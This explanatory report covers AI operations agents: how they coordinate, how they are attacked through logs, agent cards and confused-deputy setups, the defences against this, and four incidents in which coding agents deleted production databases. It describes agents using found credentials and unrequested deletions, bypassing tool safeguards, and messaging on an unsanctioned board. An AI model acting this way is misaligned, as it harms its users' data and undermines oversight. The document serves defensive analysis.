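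The larger problem is that "expertise" measures agreement with the group. If six agents are wrong and one is right, the six gain influence at the expense of the one that is right. All seven also appear to run on the same model, since the results list one model for each version of the system. Their different roles may give them different evidence, but they would all share any error in what the model has learned.

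Voting improved mABC's results. With GPT-4-Turbo, mABC scored 54.4 for finding root causes on TrainTicket and 45.5 on a set of faults from an AIOps competition, compared with 44.8 and 40.1 without voting. But a vote also gives an agent another chance to answer, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare voting with asking the agent to try again. The improvement may therefore come from the second attempt rather than the panel's judgement. They acknowledge that voting can delay decisions when there are many alerts.

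#### Do more agents or more discussion help?

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had open models debate answers to 7,300 tasks, and analysed 3,211 multi-round debates that ended in a wrong answer. The agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94.9% of these, and had problems reaching a sound consensus in 83.4%. In a sample of 500 debates that ended correctly, 91.2% also contained at least one error, but the agents were much more likely to correct it.

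Raising the number of agents from three to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. The larger groups reasoned better but more often suppressed a correct answer held by a minority. Teams whose agents all used the same model had fewer communication problems but more trouble recovering from mistakes, which Pitre and colleagues attribute to shared blind spots. Letting agents look up documents helped far more, cutting the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

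The debates covered subjects such as medicine, finance and programming, and many of the models were small, so the percentages may not apply to operations agents. However, the finding that new evidence helps more than further discussion matches what Zhao and colleagues concluded about diagnosis. In the payment incident, an agent that compares old and new servers would probably help more than three agents that debate the same graph.

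### Which remedies work across vendors?

Engineers have several ways to keep automated processes from interfering with each other. These methods work best when the platform that controls the resource enforces them, because every vendor's agent has to go through that platform to make a change. An agreement among agents covers only the agents that join it, just as STRATUS's lock covers only its own agents.

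One remedy is to let only one agent change each resource. For example, the cloud platform could allow only the reliability agent to change the number of payment servers, so the cost agent would have to ask it for changes. This would stop the two agents from repeatedly adding and removing servers, but separate resources can still affect each other. If each server opens 50 connections to a database that accepts 500, increasing the number of servers from 10 to 12 would require 600 connections, even if the servers and the database are each controlled by a single agent. The customer also has to recognise when vendors use different names for the same resource.

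A lock gives one agent temporary control, and an expiry time keeps a crashed agent from blocking the others. But a slow agent may keep working after its lock has expired. Suppose agent A gets a five-minute lock and takes eight minutes. Agent B gets the next lock after five minutes and makes a change, which A then overwrites. To prevent this, the platform can number the locks in order and reject any write whose lock number is lower than the latest. Similarly, when an update includes the version of the object that the agent originally read, Kubernetes rejects the update if the object has since changed. Neither check detects changes to related objects.

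Expiring locks can also make recovery harder. AWS manages the physical machines behind its virtual servers through leases, which are locks that must be renewed regularly. Renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases began to expire during the outage. Once DynamoDB was back, AWS had so many leases to re-establish that they timed out before the work was complete, and each failure added more work. As a simplified example, a program that sets up 20 leases a second, each lasting 300 seconds, can keep at most 6,000 active, so it could never cover 10,000 machines. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines that manage the leases, which cleared the queues.

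Agents can coordinate through a **shared change calendar**. If the cost agent has scheduled a reduction in servers for 03:00, a deployment agent can see it and postpone a risky release. This suits planned work, and a ticketing system that every vendor can read may be enough. An emergency repair at 02:40 won't be in the calendar, so the cost agent has to check again just before it acts. The calendar also lists only planned changes, some of which fail or finish late.

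**Rate limits** slow down a mistake and give people time to notice it. After the outage, AWS said it would limit how much capacity one of its load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, could remove when health checks fail. Agents from different vendors need a shared limit, because three agents that may each remove two of 20 servers in an hour can together remove six. Limits also slow down recovery. AWS's limits on requests for new virtual servers helped its systems recover, but they also made customers' requests keep failing, and AWS began to relax them only about seven hours after introducing them.

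A single coordinator, either an agent or an ordinary program, could receive every proposed change, compare the goals and decide the order. Only such a coordinator could weigh the cost agent's saving against the reliability agent's spare capacity. But if it fails, all changes may stop, and if it misunderstands an incident, every agent may follow its mistake. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, a hierarchy made groups change their minds less often but didn't reduce failures overall. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that neither central coordination nor direct communication was consistently better in teams that gained members over time.

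Competing vendors would also have to accept the same coordinator, and it would control only the changes they submitted to it. It might not see all communication between agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI agents in a test exchanged messages on a shared, unsanctioned board. A customer can require the cloud platform to reject any change to the payment service that the coordinator hasn't approved. Agents could still exchange messages elsewhere, but they couldn't use them to get around the approval.

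## How can an operations agent be deceived or impersonated?

An outsider can deceive an operations agent through the text it reads in logs and tickets. Someone can also publish an agent card that misstates who runs an agent, or use an agent with few permissions to get a more privileged one to act for them. Researchers have described all three weaknesses, mostly from tests rather than real attacks. Since nobody has a reliable way to stop false text from misleading a language model, the most useful defences limit what a deceived agent can do.

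### When telemetry contains a stranger's words

Logs sometimes record what users type. If a visitor tries to log in to the payment service under a name that doesn't exist, the log may include the name exactly as typed. An agent investigating the login errors then reads the visitor's words alongside messages from the company's own software. The language model receives both as text, and nothing forces it to treat them differently.

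In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use this to control a repair. With only an ordinary visitor's access, they caused errors whose records contained a false explanation of the fault and an unsafe remedy. Across 180 trials with three demonstration applications, the agents adopted the unsafe remedy about 90% of the time. They adopted it most often when it involved returning to an older version with known security flaws, probably because that resembles a normal rollback.

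The false text worked because it looked like a diagnosis. When Pasquini and colleagues used well-known injection phrases instead, none succeeded, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of those runs. Models have learned to reject sudden orders, but an agent diagnosing a fault has reason to consider an explanation of it.

The agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one trial, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the diagnosis. An engineer asked to approve the repair would have seen an accurate detail about a private system, and might have concluded that the agent had checked the cause too.

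These trials used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old models. GPT-4.1 was harder to deceive than GPT-4o, so current models may do better. But GPT-4.1 still accepted the false remedy 82% of the time in the more careful of the two agent designs. The trials used research agents, so there was no commercial product for a vendor to fix.

Read-only access doesn't fully solve the problem. If the monitoring agent in the payment incident accepts a false cause, it can pass that cause to the cloud agent in the `likelyCause` field. The cloud agent would be unable to trace it to a stranger's login attempt.

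### Separating data from instructions

Pasquini and colleagues tried three detectors that scan for malicious text as defences. They also built a filter called AIOpsShield, which removes text from outsiders whether or not it looks suspicious.

| Defence | Effect on the false text | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | Detected none | Flagged no clean text |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 | Detected none | Flagged no clean text |
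| DataSentinel, a research detector | Detected 15% | Flagged no clean text |
| AIOpsShield | No attack succeeded | The agent completed 17 of 36 runs, compared with 18 without the filter |

The detectors didn't block legitimate work, but they provided almost no protection. Koetzle and Pasquini explain in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?* that the false diagnoses differ too much from the attacks the detectors were trained on. They compare the filter to sanitising all untrusted input, a standard recommendation from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.

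AIOpsShield relies on the fact that a company can find out in advance where its software records outsiders' text. It works in four steps:

1. Before anyone deploys the agent, a program sends a harmless, unique marker through every input of the application that it can find.
2. The program searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. Wherever the marker turns up, an outsider's text could turn up too.
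3. For each such record, the program creates a template that separates the fixed wording from the part an outsider controls. A language model writes the templates for loosely structured logs, and Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person check them.
4. During an investigation, the filter compares each record with the templates and replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label before the agent reads it.

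A failed login might then appear as "User#12 is not registered". The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can see that one visitor caused most of the errors. Engineers can still read the original record.

The perfect score against attacks is less impressive than it looks, because AIOpsShield finds inputs with the same software that the attack used. The test therefore couldn't reveal inputs that both missed. Pasquini and colleagues reply that defenders have an advantage because they can read their own source code. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the templates stay current. If release 4.2 of the payment service writes a new kind of log message, no template will match it and the filter will let the text through. A team could withhold unmatched records, but a new fault may well produce those messages. It would be better to repeat the first three steps with every release.

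The test of legitimate work was also small, with 12 tasks run three times each. The agent never completed five of them, with or without the filter. All 12 involved either a wrong port or a missing database user, so the agent didn't need to know what customers had typed. The filter could be a problem for faults that depend on that input. If payments fail only for customers with an apostrophe in their name, for example, the filter would hide the apostrophe, and the agent would probably have to hand the case to an engineer.

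Tickets need a different approach, because the text a customer or employee writes is often the main evidence. A company can withhold any tools that make changes from the agent that reads tickets, and let it pass on only a few fixed fields, such as a service chosen from a list and the time the trouble began. Someone who writes a dishonest ticket could still direct the investigation to the wrong service, but couldn't get a persuasive paragraph to an agent with more authority. However, the next agent would also miss details that an honest customer had included.

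Removing text doesn't help if someone has falsified the measurements. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an agent that recommends software libraries based on how often they have worked. Someone falsely reports failures for a safe library, and the agent starts to recommend a malicious one. The paper suggests three checks:

- Compare the events that programs sent with the events that arrived.
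- Look for a single customer or source behind an unusual share of the results, such as 90% of one tool's failures.
- Audit changes to the rules that define success.

For the second check, the team should compare a customer's share of the failures with its share of the requests before discarding any data, because a customer that sends 90% of the requests will normally account for about 90% of the failures.

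### How a client checks an agent card

A client uses an agent card to decide where to send work and how to log in. According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, someone who substitutes a card can redirect requests to another machine, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks. Ghumare recommends treating every card as untrusted input because its descriptions go into the client's language model and may contain injected text.

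A vendor can protect its card with a digital signature, which it creates with a secret private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. The signature covers an exact sequence of characters, so one extra space would invalidate it. Because software often rearranges a JSON file without changing its meaning, the A2A Protocol specification requires both the signer and the checker to convert the card to a *canonical form*, a single standard way of writing the same content. They leave out the signatures and any fields the vendor didn't set, sort the field names alphabetically, write numbers and text in a standard way, and remove unnecessary spaces.

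A shortened card for the monitoring agent might start out like this:

```json
{"version": "3.1", "name": "Monitoring agent",
 "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false}}
```

Its canonical form is:

```json
{"capabilities":{"pushNotifications":false,"streaming":true},"name":"Monitoring agent","version":"3.1"}
```

The vendor also writes a short header, which names the signing method and identifies the key. If c is the canonical card and h is the header, the signature is

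s = Sign(private key, B(h) + "." + B(c))

where B converts its input to a restricted set of characters that is safe to send over the web. The client removes the signatures from the card it received, rebuilds the canonical form and checks

Verify(public key, B(h) + "." + B(c), s) = true

If anyone has changed even one letter of the agent's address, c is different and the check fails.

The check can also fail for a genuine card. In the example, `pushNotifications` is false, its default value. One passage of the specification requires such a field to stay if the vendor set it explicitly, but the step-by-step instructions require both sides to remove properties with default values and don't repeat the exception. If the vendor follows the first passage and the client takes the second literally, they will produce different text and the client will reject the card. The client will also reject a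 genuine card if the vendor edits it and forgets to sign it again. Customers should test verification with each vendor before they rely on it during an outage.

### Why a valid signature isn't enough

A valid signature shows that whoever holds a certain key signed this exact card, but not who that is. The header may include an address where the client can fetch the public key. An impostor can create a new pair of keys, sign a card in the monitoring vendor's name and supply the address of their own public key, and the signature would be valid. To detect the fraud, the client needs to know from another source, such as the contract with the vendor, which keys belong to that vendor.

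Checking a website's security certificate doesn't replace checking the signature on an agent's card. The certificate identifies the domain the client connected to, so if the client got the card from a catalogue, the certificate identifies the catalogue. The signature stays with the card wherever it is stored.

Signatures are also optional. The specification says vendors may sign their cards and clients should verify at least one signature before trusting a card. In AG2's software, signing and verifying are separate settings, so a vendor's signature doesn't protect a customer who hasn't turned on verification. The header doesn't have to include an expiry date either, so an old card with an address the vendor has abandoned can pass the check until the vendor retires the key. The specification forbids clients from using expired or revoked keys, and it allows several signatures on one card so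 that a vendor can change keys gradually.

Even if the card and the company behind it are genuine, the agent may be dishonest or someone may have taken control of it. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described *agent session smuggling*, in which a malicious remote agent uses the trust between two agents to manipulate its client over a whole session. Checking the card at the start wouldn't prevent this, because the card may be accurate.

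Unit 42 said that the research revealed no vulnerability in A2A itself and that the technique would affect any protocol that keeps track of earlier exchanges. This assessment comes from the researchers rather than A2A's maintainers. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents*, which credits a coordination team at Google, similarly attributes the risks to how companies implement and use the protocol. Both are probably right about the protocol, but customers still have to manage the risk. Manipulation is also harder to notice because A2A hides each agent's internal workings.

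Unit 42 recommends signed cards, human approval for critical actions, and checks for off-topic messages. In the payment incident, the cloud agent has asked why a service is slow, so a request for a list of administrator accounts should raise suspicion. A request for recent changes to access policies is harder to judge, because a wrong permission can break a service. A check that is too strict will block legitimate investigations of such faults. The cloud agent could share a fixed set of data for each kind of task and ask a person about anything else.

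An agent that receives requests also has to be sure who sent them. Ghumare recommends that servers check on every request whether the caller is allowed to see the task, because knowing an identifier such as `t-81` shouldn't be enough to read the latency report. The server should also return the same response whether the task doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to see it. Otherwise a stranger could find out which tasks exist by trying different identifiers.

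### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, found an example in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. According to The Hacker News (2025), the weakness came from default settings.

ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can share work with one another. By default, agents deployed to the same chat interface joined the same team and could discover each other. A researcher at AppOmni created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and had that user write misleading text in a ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to process the ticket, the agent brought in a more powerful one that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's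 protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests.

Neither agent exceeded its permissions. Both worked with the permissions of the administrator who had started the task, even though an ordinary user had written the text that determined what they did.

ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that this behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Customers are therefore responsible for choosing safe settings, but AppOmni says many don't realise that their agents are grouped together. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, classes the finding as risk research, not as an incident. It also notes that customers can control who may discover or invoke an agent and which data the agent can reach.

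A comparison of two permission rules shows why the problem is difficult. Let I be what the person who started the task may do, and G what the agent may do. A common rule allows only actions in

I ∩ G

The sign ∩ means that an action must belong to both sets. This gives little protection when the person is an administrator, because I then contains nearly everything. A stricter rule adds W, which is what the writer of the text may do:

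I ∩ G ∩ W

This would have prevented the leak, since the user who wrote the ticket wasn't allowed to read the confidential one. But it would also stop much of a help desk's ordinary work, because employees open tickets for things they can't do themselves, such as getting access to a shared folder. The strict rule is therefore practical only if a person can approve exceptions.

AppOmni recommends *supervised mode*, in which a person reviews each action, for tools that change records or send email. It also recommends dividing agents into teams that each have only what one kind of task requires. This limits the damage a deceived agent can do, but it also prevents an agent from getting help outside its team with an unexpected request. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for such attacks, though customers can change these settings without buying it.

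The ServiceNow case also shows that agents that seem harmless can be dangerous, since the leak required only reading one ticket and writing to another. AWS's agent has similar abilities in its default mode, where it reads a company's data and posts its findings to tickets and chat channels. A customer should check who can read those tickets and channels, even if the agent can't change servers.

Separately, AppOmni combined ServiceNow's built-in agents with a way to impersonate users. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* reports that someone who impersonated an administrator could have used one of these agents to create a new administrator account. AppOmni found that people could run an agent outside testing even if the customer hadn't deployed it to a suitable channel, which customers had generally assumed was impossible. Customers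 should therefore disable built-in agents that they don't need.

### Credentials for a single task

A deceived agent can do only what its credentials allow. Many systems give a program a long-lived credential that covers everything it might ever need, so ordinary mistakes can also cause a lot of damage. The alternative is to issue a credential for each task, as AWS does when an operator approves a directed action. For the payment rollback, it could contain these limits:

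| Limit | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The deployment agent | Use by another agent |
| Task | Change request CHG-1042 | Use for a different change |
| Operation | Install release 4.1, or restore 4.2 | Deleting the service or installing anything else |
| Resource | Payment servers, one at a time | Changes to checkout or the database |
| Expiry | 30 minutes | Use next week |

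If such a credential can't go directly to the agent that needs it, the A2A Protocol specification recommends encrypting any sensitive content and binding the credential to the agent that requested it, so that no other agent can use it.

A short expiry time can interrupt legitimate work. A ten-minute credential would have expired before STRATUS finished many of its benchmark repairs, which took 13.5 minutes on average. If that happened halfway through a rollback, some payment servers would run 4.1 and others 4.2, and the agent could neither finish the rollback nor undo it. The agent should therefore check before each step that enough time remains to complete the step and reverse it. The credential in the table also allows the agent to restore 4.2, so that it can undo the rollback.

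These limits don't make the diagnosis more reliable. If false telemetry leads the agent to propose rolling back a healthy release, and a person approves the change, the credential will still allow it. The damage would be limited to one service and half an hour of access.

### A broker that checks every tool call

A *policy broker* is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and either passes on or refuses each tool call. Zhao and colleagues include a similar control in their design for operations agents, a single gate that every change to a system must go through.

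The broker can be ordinary software with fixed rules. It looks at the requested operation and its arguments and ignores the agent's explanation, so persuasive text in a log has no effect on it. A call goes through only if

identity ∧ task ∧ operation ∧ resource ∧ limits ∧ approval

are all in order. The broker confirms which agent is calling, that its task is still open, that the task allows this operation on this resource, and that the change stays within limits such as one server at a time. If the operation requires a person's approval, the broker checks that too. It should also hold the credentials for the tools itself, because an agent with its own copy could bypass the broker.

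Writing the rules is harder than checking them. A rule against installing older versions would have stopped the unsafe remedy that Pasquini and colleagues' agents accepted most often, but it would also have stopped the correct repair in the payment incident, which was to go back from release 4.2 to 4.1. The rule therefore has to list which earlier releases are safe, and someone has to update the list whenever engineers discover a new security flaw.

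Wrong refusals add up over a long investigation. Suppose an agent makes 30 legitimate tool calls and the broker wrongly refuses 1% of such calls. If the errors are independent, the chance that the investigation meets at least one wrong refusal is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to about 3%. A team can estimate its own rate by running the broker for a few weeks without letting it block anything, then asking engineers which of the calls it would have refused were legitimate.

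There is some evidence that such controls work in practice. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system for cloud engineering that combines verified identities, permissions limited by policy, and isolation. In its evaluation, every run ended in either a verified deployment or a recorded failure after a limited number of retries, and a recorded failure is much better than a faulty deployment that nobody notices. But a broker that refused every call would also produce only recorded failures, so this result can't show how much legitimate work the controls blocked.

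If an agent can edit the broker's rules, someone who deceives the agent can have it remove a restriction and then make the harmful change. A customer should prevent every agent from editing these rules and have a second person review each change to them. AWS's agent has a similar safeguard, in that it refuses to change permission boundaries.

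## What has happened when agents damaged production systems?

Agents have deleted live databases while doing routine jobs such as moving a website or changing its pages. Most were coding agents that developers had connected to production, the systems that real users depend on. None of the four cases examined here involved a product sold for IT operations. Nobody knows how often such damage happens, because the published counts don't include the actions agents carried out safely.

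The cases go back at least to the Replit incident of July 2025, when an agent wiped a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Madden (2026) lists it with several others in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. The people involved in the later cases have given fuller accounts.

### A course platform loses its infrastructure

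Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. He published a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, under the username alexeyondata.

Grigorev managed his infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a list of the resources it manages. Claude advised him to keep the new website separate from the setup that already ran the course platform, but he combined them to save $5 to $10 a month. The loss then happened in four steps.

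1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform assumed that nothing existed yet and began creating everything again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent, and told it to find the duplicates and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two setups. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
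4. The agent had trouble deleting the duplicates one by one, so it announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue.

The command deleted the database, the network and the servers behind two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. AWS support found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

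Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* points out that Grigorev teaches Terraform in his courses, so inexperience doesn't explain the loss. The agent's command would have been a reasonable way to remove the duplicates with the state file from that evening, but the mistake was in a file Grigorev hadn't looked at. Terraform can list what it is about to delete, and that list would have included the course database.

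Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan by hand. He also turned on deletion protection and stored backups outside Terraform's control. An automatic job now restores the latest backup to a new database every night and checks that it can read the data.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident of 24 April 2026 in a public post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (the date comes from the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*). He was using the coding program Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

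The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. It ran into a mismatched credential and decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

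Accounts differ on which company's credential the agent used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, describes it as an AWS key. But Crane writes that it was a Railway token he had created to add and remove custom web domains. Abdelwahab's reply for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also describes a Railway token stored on the user's machine. Smith's description is almost certainly wrong, because the founder and the host agree on this point even though they disagree about much else.

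Crane argues that Railway gave him no way to limit the token, and that every token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit tokens to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, and he mentions finer permissions only for logins by third-party apps. If Crane needed to manage the domains of the live service, even the narrowest suitable token might have been able to delete the live database.

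Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so Crane lost access to those too and had to restore a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered all of it, according to Abdelwahab, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Crane's first post, which doesn't mention the recovery, makes the loss seem permanent.

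The agent deleted a volume through Railway's API, where deletion was immediate, whereas deletions made on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API and now also delays the deletion of backups.

Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and many people have since quoted its "confession". The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model asked for an explanation afterwards writes a plausible one. The record of the request is better evidence, and it shows the agent deleted something nobody had asked it to delete. The agent also quoted the rule it had broken, which forbade destructive commands in *git*, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule didn't cover deleting a volume.

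### A live database used as a scratch copy

The third case is less well documented, because the evidence for it is one developer's Reddit post. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes the case in detail, and the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page lists it under 28 July 2026.

While reworking the comparison pages of a personal website, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and fix problems with the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure in line with the program that uses it. Before Prisma plans a change, it can replay all earlier changes in a *shadow database*, a disposable copy that it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database, and Prisma emptied the live database.

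All 22 tables lost their data, including users, reviews and nearly 130 records of the tools the site compared. Two tables disappeared entirely because the project's history of changes was out of date and didn't include them. Backups and other sources still held most of the information, but the developer had to rebuild part of the site.

Prisma had already tried to prevent this kind of accident. Since August 2025, it has asked for explicit confirmation when it recognises that an agent is trying to reset a database (Prisma, 2025). The safeguard didn't apply here because the agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, and Prisma empties a shadow database without asking. Blocking dangerous commands individually works only if someone has identified all of them.

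Madden, who writes for Prisma, points out another weakness of such warnings. When a tool refuses to run a dangerous command without a person present, its error message often names the option that skips the check, and an agent trying to finish its task may use it. Prisma 8 has no reset command and needs no shadow database. Madden is promoting that version, but removing a dangerous command does protect against mistakes by both people and agents.

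### Amazon disputes the role of Kiro

In mid-December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of AWS's 39 regions. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, was involved. According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

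Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also denied that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December event are compatible, because a misconfigured role could have allowed Kiro to delete an environment that it had decided to delete. In its rebuttal, Amazon didn't address the claim that Kiro made that decision. Neither account includes the task the engineers gave Kiro, so an outsider can't judge whether deletion was a foolish choice or a normal way of doing it.

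An AWS spokesperson said in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro asks for permission before every action by default. If Kiro did delete the environment, someone probably either approved the deletion or had changed that setting. The Decoder adds that Amazon's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as human operators, with no mandatory review by a colleague. Amazon has since made such a review mandatory for access to production.

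### The four cases compared

| | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | Supabase project | AWS Cost Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | February 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 | December 2025 |
| **Agent** | Claude Code | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | Kiro, according to the press |
| **Task** | Move another website to AWS, then delete duplicates | Routine work in staging | Rework web pages and repair the database's structure | Unspecified changes |
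| **Access** | Could create and delete the whole setup | Found a token for the whole Railway account | The live database, with freedom to run commands | A misconfigured role |
| **Action** | Ran `terraform destroy` with the wrong state file | Deleted a volume with one request | Named the live database as the scratch copy | Deleted and recreated an environment, according to the press |
| **Missing check** | A review of what the command would delete | A delay or confirmation for deletions by program | A confirmation before emptying the scratch copy | A colleague's review |
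| **Recovery** | About 24 hours | More than 30 hours | No time given; backups incomplete | 13 hours, according to the press |
| **Changes afterwards** | A person runs all Terraform commands; backups tested nightly | 48-hour delay on all deletions | Prisma 8 has no scratch copy | Mandatory review for production access |

### Did the agent err, or were the permissions wrong?

When an agent damages a production system, people usually say either that the agent made a mistake or that someone gave it too much access. One way to test these explanations is to change one condition at a time and ask whether the damage would still have happened.

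The damage at PocketOS required both the agent's mistake and its excessive access. It would not have happened if the agent had asked Crane about the mismatched credential, or if the token had worked only for domains. The same is true of the Supabase project, where read-only access to the live database would have stopped the command.

Overly broad permissions explain the DataTalks.Club case less well. Grigorev had asked the agent to delete cloud resources, so it needed permission to delete them. Narrower credentials would have helped only if he had first separated the two projects, as Claude had recommended. The agent made a serious mistake when it swapped the state files, but the person watching it accepted the result. Deletion protection on the database would probably have stopped both the agent and the person supervising it.

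Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake in the AWS case, because the access role made the damage possible. But the public facts aren't enough to tell whether an engineer with that role would have been as likely as the agent to delete the environment.

Madden's explanation that these are "tool failures" fits the Supabase case best, because few people would expect a command that compares two structures to erase a database. It also fits PocketOS fairly well, since Railway's website would have allowed 48 hours to undo the same deletion. It is less convincing for `terraform destroy`, whose name is a clear warning.

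Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition an operator could have changed, which favours the permission explanation from the start. Customers can restrict a token before the work begins, but they can't retrain the model. Anthropic can retrain it, so the agent's mistake is a reasonable root cause for Anthropic to investigate. Each company in these disputes tends to attribute the cause to someone else, although Railway and Grigorev admitted mistakes of their own.

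Better models should make harmful actions rarer, and narrower access limits the damage when one happens. Crane expected vendors to tell him he should have used a better model, so he stressed that he had used the most expensive one available. Three months later, a newer Claude model emptied the Supabase database. Paying for the best model is therefore not enough protection, although two cases are too few to tell whether the newer model makes such mistakes less often.

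Restricting an agent's access is also hard because its real access includes every credential it can find. A team that reviews only the permissions it has granted will underestimate that access. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes another wipe of a production database. The agent inherited production credentials, without looking for them, from a settings file already in its working folder. The company had limited its automatic deployment pipeline to two safe database commands, but the agent's session had no such limit. At PocketOS, nobody had given the agent the token.

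### Why the counts don't give a rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI, including a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if customers worry about such damage. The count is still evidence that the four cases above aren't isolated. But Cyera included only cases that ended in damage, so the collection leaves out every time an agent changed a database safely.

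The rate of harm per action is

rate = harmful actions / all actions

and the count provides only part of the top line. If agents had carried out a million actions in the same period, 188 harmful ones would mean one in about 5,300. If they had carried out ten billion, it would be one in about 53 million. A company that lets an agent take 1,000 actions a day would expect damage about every five days at the first rate, and about once in 146 years at the second.

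StackGen, another vendor, reports nine destructive cases among more than 109,000 incidents, or about one in 12,000. This is a share of incidents rather than of agent actions, and one incident can involve hundreds of actions by an agent or none. The result also depends on which incidents StackGen collected and what it counted as destructive, so it can't be compared with Cyera's figure.

The number of cases is uncertain too, because most become public only if someone chooses to talk about them. Crane and Grigorev wrote about their own losses, and the AWS case came from people who spoke to a newspaper. A company that quietly restored a backup would appear in neither count. But dramatic cases are retold many times, and a careless researcher could count one twice if the retellings disagree, as they do about the PocketOS token.

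People who know all the facts may still disagree about which incidents to count. In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages on its shopping website and app. According to press reports summarised by Nolan (2026) in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon has said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its cause was a user error unrelated to the AI. A count could therefore include several of these outages, one or none, depending on whose description is accepted.

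A useful estimate of how often agents damage production systems would require a log of every action by a group of agents chosen before anyone knew the results. It would also require a comparison with people doing the same work, since engineers also delete production databases by mistake. If agents made this mistake half as often per task but carried out ten times as many tasks, a company would still have five times as many deletions.

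### What this means for operations agents

The four cases don't show that operations products are unsafe in their usual settings. The limits that AWS sets on its operations agent, for instance, would have prevented the agent's built-in tools from deleting Grigorev's or Crane's database. Some teams that build their own agents have set similar limits. Snowflake's *The Path to Autonomous Data Engineering* (2026) describes an agent that investigates failures in the company's data processing, tests a repair and proposes it as a code change, but a person decides whether to use it.

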